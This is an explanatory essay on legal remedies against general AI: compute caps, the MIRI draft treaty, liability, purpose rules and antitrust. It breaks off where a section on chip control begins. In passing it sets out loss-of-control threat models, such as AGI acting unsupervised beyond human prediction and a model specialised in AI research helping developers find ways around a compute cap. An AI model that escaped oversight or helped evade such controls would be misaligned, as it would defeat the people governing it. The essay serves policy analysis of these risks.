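# Compute caps, liability and purpose rules as ways to stop general AI

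## What general AI is and the two lists of remedies

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across most domains. According to the physicist Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build AGI. Two groups of critics want the law to stop them. Safety advocates fear that people would lose control of such a system. Ethics critics reject AGI as a goal because of the harm AI companies already do, the power that the work puts in a few hands, and how hard it is to test a system with no defined use.

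The two groups ask for different laws. Safety advocates want limits on the computation that goes into a model, control over AI chips, and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Ethics critics want rules tied to a stated purpose, documentation of training data, audits and antitrust. The lists partly overlap, and people on each side have sometimes backed items on the other's list.

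### How a general-purpose model is made

A general-purpose model is a trained model that people can use for many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The core of each model is a neural network, which consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by running a training program, not by writing instructions for each task. The program measures how changing the weights affects a numerical score, adjusts them to improve it, and repeats this a huge number of times.

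To train a language model, developers first gather terabytes of text, a large fraction of all the good text people have ever written, and often add images, sound and video. The score then measures how well the network predicts the next piece of text. The network becomes general because the text records people doing many kinds of work, and it has to learn something of each kind to predict the text. GPT-4 ended up with abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw. There is therefore no separate step that makes the model general for lawmakers to find. The law can still cover the data's source, the developer's right to it, and the purpose the collector gave.

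Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could verify and enforce limits through the existing supply chain. The size of a training run on these chips is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Aguirre put the leading models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do as many. Limiting this computation is the clearest way for a legislature to stop a model from existing, because it can require a developer to count the operations, report them and stay under a limit. The same hardware can differ tenfold in speed depending on the precision of the numbers and the chip's architecture, so Aguirre suggests standardising the count on 16-bit arithmetic with agreed conversion factors.

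After the main run, developers train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer and tasks that it completes correctly, and by teaching it to work through problems in steps before answering. They also connect it to tools such as web search and to "scaffolding", software that passes work between several copies of a model. Some of the gain appears only at inference, when the trained model runs to produce outputs, and a limit on training alone would not cover the computation used then. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in one reasoning test. A competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, so hardware would have to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to keep pace. Matching the speed at which people process text takes only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

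Deployment is the last stage, when the company sells access to the model or releases its weights. Audits of a finished product, duties that depend on its intended purpose, and lawsuits over harm mostly start at this point, although a developer who expects to lose a lawsuit may change plans much earlier. Rules that apply only once a model is sold leave a gap, because a company can run the finished model internally for as long as it likes before selling it.

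### What counts as AGI

Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, which is the starting point of *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to leaked documents that Aguirre recounts, the company's contract with Microsoft defined AGI more crudely, as AI that brought OpenAI $100 billion.

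Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level" because people's abilities differ too much for there to be a single human level, and because AI is far better than people at some things, such as arithmetic and memory, and worse at others. He prefers a series of grades. "Human-competitive" systems perform a broad range of tasks about as well as an ordinary professional, and "expert-competitive" systems do most tasks as well as experts but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above top expert level, without help, and learns new skills as it goes. No single person meets that standard. Superintelligence goes further and outperforms even large groups of experts.

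Alongside the ladder, Aguirre offers a three-part test that reads AGI as Autonomous General Intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A chess program has high intelligence in this sense but almost no generality. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but lack autonomy, because it leaves every action to its user. Aguirre thinks the danger arises when all three are high at once, a combination he regarded in 2025 as unique to humans.

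The test has a weakness as a legal trigger. In his own survey of AI abilities, he notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent with a software wrapper. If so, a customer can add autonomy in an afternoon to a model that its maker sold as a passive assistant. All three properties also come in degrees, so a court would need a threshold for each.

Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Reports differ on the company's own position. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model likely marks the onset of AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company was not officially calling it AGI, though Brockman personally thought "we're there". At the same briefing Brockman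 called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks and dismisses the term as marketing.

Legislators face a difficulty because a law against AGI might come too late under OpenAI's charter definition but still be in time under Aguirre's "full" definition. For a law written now, "preventing AGI" may well mean stopping the next step, either a more autonomous successor or superintelligence.

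### The pause letter and the reply

The two camps split publicly in March 2023 over the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, and liability for harm that AI causes.

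To support its opening claim about profound risks, the institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation and replied on 31 March through DAIR, an AI ethics research institute. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

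The four listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power as harms, in a passage reproduced in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. A six-month pause would address none of these, since the companies would go on selling the models they already had. The four also rejected the choice the letter offered, writing that the race to larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They wanted a say over what companies build and for whom.

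Yet the two sides were closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. The four agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, including watermarking, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The institute replied that it did worry about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Tech Policy Press that the letter's hypotheticals had little to do with real models, but he strongly endorsed outside audits. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch refused to support the letter, calling its suggestions unsuitable for containing the real risks of general-purpose AI.

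Mitchell's complaint was narrower, and may be the most useful one for anyone drafting a law. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute had given no measure. Safety advocates now propose a ceiling in FLOP, which provides one, but it measures the computation that went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

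### The case for limiting power

Aguirre's essay, written two years after the letter, makes the safety case more fully. A conventional program rarely does anything outside its design. A narrow AI system may surprise people with a chess move, but it will only play chess. He argues that nobody can fully predict what tasks a general-purpose model can do, how it will do them, or what the results will be. If such a system were more competent than people and acted unsupervised, they could not control it, because they could neither understand nor predict it.

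He adds that many of the dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. An obedient AGI could still put most people out of work, move economic power to a few giant companies, make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and frighten rival states into war. The ethics critics share his worry about concentrated power but disagree with his claim that runaway systems are a real prospect, which the Stochastic Parrots authors regard as a distraction.

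Aguirre proposes four measures. Developers would account for all the computation they use to train and run models. Governments would cap that computation by law and through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability, with safe harbours (conditions that free a developer from the stricter rule) for weaker or more controllable systems. Regulation would be tiered, and developers of the most capable systems would have to guarantee safety and control before building them. He aims the caps mainly at superintelligence and the liability at general AI, so his plan relies on a firm prohibition to stop superintelligence but on a financial deterrent to stop general AI. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning capable systems that don't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence and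 that stay under human control.

Many safety advocates now seek to prohibit superintelligence, the step beyond general AI, rather than general AI itself. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

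### The case for limiting scope

Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres set out the ethics critics' engineering argument in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They spend most of the article tracing the pursuit of AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics through related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. That history is contentious, but the argument about testing does not depend on it.

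Gebru and Torres argue, roughly, that to test a product for safety, an engineer needs to know what it is for, who will use it and under what conditions. Those facts determine which trials to run and which failures count. When a system is offered for any task, those facts are missing, so its maker cannot draw up a representative set of trials, and buyers cannot learn from any result what the system should *not* do. In the words that Jaiswal quotes, "one cannot design appropriate tests". Enormous datasets make the problem worse because developers who train on them are less likely to document them or to know what is in them. Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build an "everything system" is inherently unsafe, and that researchers should instead build well-scoped systems with a defined task.

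Companies test general models all the time, so the argument holds in a somewhat weaker form, which is that developers can test a general model for particular dangers and uses but cannot certify it as a whole. For example, OpenAI tested Astra for hacking ability, and Horne reports that it became the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Testing for that one known danger does little to show whether the model is fit to advise a patient or screen a job applicant, and nothing to show whether it is fit for uses that nobody has listed. To conclude that nobody should build a general model, one must also assume that society should not accept products that can't be certified as a whole. People already accept ordinary computers, which have no defined use either. A defender of the argument can answer that a chip designer at least specifies what the processor must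 do with each instruction, whereas no developer can write such a specification for a language model's answers.

Safety researchers Cohen, Kolt and Bengio also reason from testing, urging governments in *Science* to plan for AI systems that cannot be safely tested. They worry that the testing itself could be dangerous, which leads to limits on how capable a system may become. Gebru and Torres complain that there is nothing definite to test against, which leads to a rule that developers must say what a system is for. If regulators took that rule literally, the developer of a system meant to do everything could not comply.

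Antitrust is on the ethics critics' list for a different reason. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, writes of "pathologies of scale," in which large models need so much computing power and data that the biggest technology companies control most of them.

 On the AI Now Institute's account, the same concentration goes along with discrimination, security flaws and environmental damage.

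*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from a leading machine-learning conference, makes the newer scientific case. Mitchell is one of its sixteen authors. The paper describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word creates an illusion of consensus about goals. Vague goals produce bad science, because an experimenter who has not said what "understanding" means cannot show that a benchmark measures it. Researchers present choices about values as technical ones, and they adopt goals because of money or luck, as when they define AGI by economic value. Other disciplines and communities get no say. The remaining trap, "generality debt", is closest to Gebru and Torres's argument. Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it should do, and the postponed work grows. The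 paper also lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a model can do to its performance on data it has never seen.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address researchers, and they propose specific goals, a plurality of approaches and wider participation rather than laws. Their argument is also stronger against AGI as a research goal than against the possibility of building it, since OpenAI developed Astra without an agreed definition. For legislators, the lesson is mostly about drafting. If a statute simply banned "AGI", the dispute over what the term means would move to the courts. A FLOP ceiling or a duty to state a purpose would avoid that, but Aguirre's liability rule would not, because someone has to decide when a system is autonomous, general and intelligent enough for the rule to apply.

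### Four questions for any remedy

It matters whether a remedy acts before the model exists. Once a developer has the weights, it can copy them like any other file, so a fine or a recall comes late.

The test for each remedy is whether generality triggers it. A rule that applies equally to a chess program and an AGI may do a lot of good, but it gives a developer no particular reason to prefer the chess program. A rule can also fail in the opposite way, if it covers narrow uses but leaves out a general model because the model was not built for any particular use.

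Inspectors can check compliance with a compute cap by counting chips and, with more difficulty, operations. It is much harder to establish whether a developer sincerely meant a model for one purpose.

A remedy adopted by one country may not work across borders. If that country forbids a training run, the developer may rent computers in another, and customers at home may still reach the finished model over the internet.

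## Caps on training compute

A regulator can apply a compute cap before a model exists, because developers know roughly how much computation a planned run will need. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a limit that works this year may not work in a few years.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

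training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the network's weights. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 10¹⁴ tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

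Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only the active ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all the parameters would give eighteen times as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists the run at 3 × 10²⁴. Sparsity also gets more ability out of each operation, which a cap in FLOP does nothing to discourage. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that, compared with using all the parameters, using one in eight is worth a threefold increase in compute and using one in thirty a sixfold increase.

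The formula covers a single training run on text that people wrote. Modern development involves more than that, and Aguirre gives rules for the rest in an appendix to his essay. He counts every computation that could have changed a given output of the model, including data preparation, the main run, fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller set of examples) and the inference that produced the output. If an input came from another AI model, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a person has changed the material significantly. In doubtful cases a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

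These rules matter most for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company uses the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP model to write 10¹³ tokens of answers, then trains a model a tenth of its size on them. By the formula, training the smaller model takes only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre would add the larger model's 6 × 10²⁶ and roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for writing the answers, for a total of about 6.3 × 10²⁶. Without his rule, a company could keep every model under the cap and still build up far more computation than the cap allows, by training each new model on the outputs of the last. Under his rule, a model trained on the outputs of two separate 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP models would already be over 10²⁷ FLOP.

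The rule is harder to apply to text from the open web, because chatbots wrote some of the recent pages. A strict reading would add ChatGPT's compute to the total for any model that trained on a page ChatGPT wrote. A regulator would probably have to exempt incidental text, and some developers would then pass off deliberate distillation as incidental.

Aguirre is more lenient about failed experiments. If a developer trains ten trial models and a person picks one, the computation used for the other nine does not count. The cap would therefore apply to the final training run but exempt most experiments, which use a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, from a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips, puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion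 in 2024, although the final training run shrank. Because the exemption requires a person to choose the model, it would presumably shrink if companies let a program choose instead.

Scher and colleagues instead define a training run to include large searches over settings, as long as the search updates a model's parameters. However, they count only the computation that adjusts parameters, which seems to leave out the teacher's share of the computation behind a distilled model. To close a loophole for developers who train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

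### Aguirre's cap and the models of late 2026

Aguirre proposes initial limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation behind any output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on a system's running speed. Companies would have to report computation of at least 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually through cryptographic proof attached to each output. In his example of how a government might begin, the US executive branch would tell companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, then negotiate with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips. Their agreement would create an international agency to oversee the cap, and security features in the chips would help enforce it. Nobody could train or deploy a model above either limit until the signatories agreed to lift the cap.

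When Aguirre published these numbers in March 2025, no existing model had been trained with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. He estimated that this was ten to a hundred times the compute used for the leading models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a tenfold margin would last 1.4 years and a hundredfold margin 2.9 years.

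By December 2026 most or all of the margin has probably gone, although companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate is more than a year old, since it appears in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a September 2025 forecasting question on whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Outsiders now think someone has reached that level, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, estimates around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos from the chips that Anthropic likely used.

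OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The total compute also depends on how long the chips ran. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and developers get 40% of that in practice, the cluster would pass Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in just under four months. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that has become the usual unit of computing capacity. If it also ran at 40% of its capacity, it could reach the cap in about three weeks.

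None of these estimates would be good enough for a court. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that when developers disclose too little, its researchers infer a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. That works for tracking a trend, but it would overestimate the compute used by developers who get high scores with little of it, so an enforceable cap needs the developers' own records.

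Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is now roughly the training compute of the best current models. It would still block the next large step, since *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a 2028 model. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman has said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it will cross most people's threshold for AGI. If he is right, a cap adopted now would take effect at about the same time as AGI arrives and would mostly limit later models.

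The cap would affect general models far more than narrow ones, even though it isn't defined by generality. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Aguirre expects developers with a fixed amount of compute to use perhaps half of it for general training and the rest to make the model extremely good at a narrower range of tasks. How safe that is depends on the tasks they choose, since a model that specialised in AI research could help its developers find ways around the cap.

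### The MIRI draft agreement

A November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one-thousandth of Aguirre's cap. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

A developer would need permission for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer's government would hand over the training code, the data and a compute estimate in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would have no oversight. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because governments cannot recall weights already downloaded but can stop anyone from making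 large changes to them. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, including some that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Scher and colleagues set their limit below these models because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They did not expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be dangerous using 2025 methods, but they wanted a margin in case methods improved.

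The lower threshold is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² operations, so nobody is likely to cross that threshold by accident. The same chips would take two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴.

The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The comparison is loose, because companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because they thought that merely running the models of August 2025 could not bring superintelligence much closer. They warn that once a model can automate a large part of AI research, governments will also have to control inference, which is more invasive. OpenAI released Astra thirteen months later. If Astra or one of its competitors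 is that capable, a treaty with these thresholds would already need controls on inference.

### How long a cap holds

Suppose that an ability takes C₀ FLOP to train with today's methods, and that the law caps training at a lower number, C. If methods improve g-fold a year, the same ability takes C₀/gᵗ FLOP after t years. Developers can reach it legally once that number has fallen to C, which happens after

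t = ln(C₀/C) / ln(g)

If the ability now needs a hundred times more compute than the cap allows, the cap holds for about 4.2 years when g is 3 and for 2 years when g is 10. Because this time grows with the logarithm of that ratio, a much stricter cap adds little to it. Lowering the cap tenfold adds 2.1 years when g is 3 and one year when g is 10. If C₀ is already below the cap, the cap does nothing to prevent that ability.

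Estimates of g vary widely. The usual figure is about 3, from Ho and colleagues (2024). Scher and colleagues use it, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which estimates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a higher central estimate. It uses benchmark results to place models on a common capability scale, then splits each model's score into a part that grows with the logarithm of training compute and a remainder that reflects how good its methods are. The remainder rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models, while multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 6 (e raised to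 the power 0.297/0.168). This estimate is extremely uncertain, and other versions of the calculation give anything from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. For the models with the best methods at each date, the central estimate is 9.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. This is close to what a legislator needs to know, because a cap fails when developers under it can match models that once required more compute than it allows. But the data are thin. For some levels of ability, much of the evidence depends on a single starting model, such as Grok 3, and many company models are missing because their compute is secret.

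The table applies the formula to each estimate, for a cap a hundred times and a thousand times below what an ability needs today.

| Source of the estimate | g per year | Years to close a 100-fold gap | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, from Ho and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 6.6 to 2.6 | 10.0 to 3.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
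| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best methods | 9 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* | 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The largest models of late 2026 exceed the MIRI threshold by a factor of roughly a thousand. On these estimates, if research continued as before, developers could train a model as capable as today's best under that threshold in two to ten years.

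Some of the high figures probably overstate how fast a well-designed cap would weaken. A small model may catch up partly through distillation, in which its developers train it on a larger model's outputs. The measurements include only the small model's own compute, while Aguirre's rules would add the larger model's. A cap that counts both should therefore last longer than the table suggests, if regulators can detect the distillation.

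### Whether better methods need more compute

All these estimates cover years when the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. A cap would stop that growth, and better methods might then arrive more slowly.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer training methods and found that the gains in efficiency depend heavily on scale. The baseline was the LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer, which nearly all current models use. At the level of ability that a modern network reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. In an extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the change from LSTM to transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 352. That change accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest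 came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If that is right, much of what looked like steady progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Ho and colleagues estimate a total improvement of 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year on average. If compute were frozen, developers would lose the part of that improvement that comes from scaling up, and the yearly improvement factor, g, would fall.

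That is only partly reassuring, because the remaining progress would come in jumps. A single invention on the scale of the transformer would close a hundredfold gap at once, with little warning. Scher and colleagues make a similar point with a smaller estimate of the transformer's contribution, a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in a single step.

Researchers also need compute to find better methods. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes companies spending heavily on experiments to see which training recipes work. It quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that developers want to be sure of the algorithm before they commit to a long run. A limit on all of a company's computation would therefore slow the search for better methods. But a limit on each finished model might speed it up, because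 a developer who isn't allowed to build a bigger model has more chips left for experiments. Aguirre's exemption for discarded trials might have the same effect.

By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats algorithmic progress as largely ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may be able to automate fairly early. Progress could then be faster than it has been historically, even without larger training runs. But automated researchers also run on chips, so any speedup would depend on how much inference the law allowed.

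The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has observed a research field working under a compute cap. The *Origin* paper supports both sides. It found that the transformer's advantage is small in small runs, which suggests that researchers limited to such runs might miss the next big idea. But it also measured how the advantage grows and projected it to runs far larger than its own. Other researchers could do the same, and even the MIRI thresholds would allow experiments much bigger than those in the paper. It seems safer to plan for a g of at least 3.

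### From training to inference

Developers have also moved some training compute from predicting text to the later, reward-based stage, which is how GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final run. A cap would still cover this compute, since Aguirre counts the later stage, as do Scher and colleagues. The shift may not continue for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic expected that they could keep expanding reasoning training at the same pace for only another year or two before running short of chips.

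The larger gap is inference, which a limit on training does not cover. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better inference algorithms but let companies run existing models as much as they like on monitored chips, subject to checks that the chips are not doing prohibited work.

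Aguirre's speed limit is meant to address this gap. The limit, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. He estimates that processing text at human pace takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so a system at the limit could run 10,000 to 100,000 such streams at once. The limit would still allow a system comparable to a very large organisation, and would mainly stop it from becoming much larger or faster.

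A cap's effect also depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre counts copies that pass work to each other as one system, because each copy's computation can change the others' outputs. Colossus 2 could run fifteen groups of copies, each at the full limit, if the groups never exchanged anything. An inspector would have to verify that the groups were separate.

Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would restrict autonomous systems to some extent, because it counts all the compute behind an output, including the system's own earlier work. A model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then ran continuously at the maximum speed, with each step building on the last, would reach the limit in 58 days, unless a person made a significant change to its material and so restarted the count. The rule would barely affect a chatbot that answers separate questions, but an agent that pursued one project for months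 would eventually have to stop or involve a person. Checking compliance would require a complete history of what the agent had used.

Better methods also weaken a speed limit. Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies, so these numbers are not estimates of g. They still suggest that a system running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 2028 will get considerably more done than one running at that speed today.

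### Lowering the cap or restricting research

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, raised several of these problems in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The EU had just adopted extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed threshold. Small new models were beating much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, distillation and extra computation at inference all improved a model's abilities without adding much to its training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

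Later models have given more examples. GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, and Transformer notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Across the field, though, compute and capability remain closely linked, which is why Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy. Hooker's examples show that a cap will miss some capable models and block some harmless ones, but not that a developer could have built Astra with the compute of GPT-4.

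Hooker was also writing about thresholds that trigger paperwork, and her remedy does not carry over well to a ban. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who must examine every model above a threshold will want to raise it as the number of models grows, but a cap meant to keep an ability out of reach has to be lowered over time. A statute that used the same number for both purposes would fail at one of them within a few years.

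Aguirre accepts that the cap would have to fall, and his plan lets the international agency lower it to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk. After thirty days, the change needs the approval of an executive council on which the United States and China each have a veto.

If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP has to drop to about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years and 1.7 × 10²² after ten to keep the same abilities out of reach. Those sixteen H100s could complete a training run at that last limit in under two weeks. If g is 10, the cap reaches 10²² in five years. By then the law would apply to small firms and university departments as well as a few giant companies. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous too, and they doubt that anyone could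 or should monitor those.

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must restrict the research itself. Article VIII of the draft covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. A research division would label each restricted activity either controlled, meaning it could be monitored, or prohibited. Governments would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

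This would do more than any change in the threshold to make a cap last, because it acts on g directly. At a g of 1.2, a hundredfold gap would take 25 years to close. It is also the hardest part of the plan to carry out. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. No court has settled whether that is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have ruled on it after a magazine tried to print the workings of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium also helped nuclear secrecy. Knowledge of machine learning is already spread across companies and universities worldwide, and a better training method may be only a few pages long. The line between general and applied work would also be hard to police,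 because a technique that helps a model reason about materials may help it reason about everything.

A cap in one country would mostly move the work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement against others, might gain a couple of years.

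Aguirre does not expect his cap to stop general AI, even with international agreement. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and concedes that "unless it is quite low", a cap is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. If Astra is close to AGI and took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the cap would have to be well below that, perhaps 10²⁵ or the 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft. Without limits on research, such a cap would delay new models like Astra by a few years and leave Astra itself running.

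## Control of AI chips and data centres

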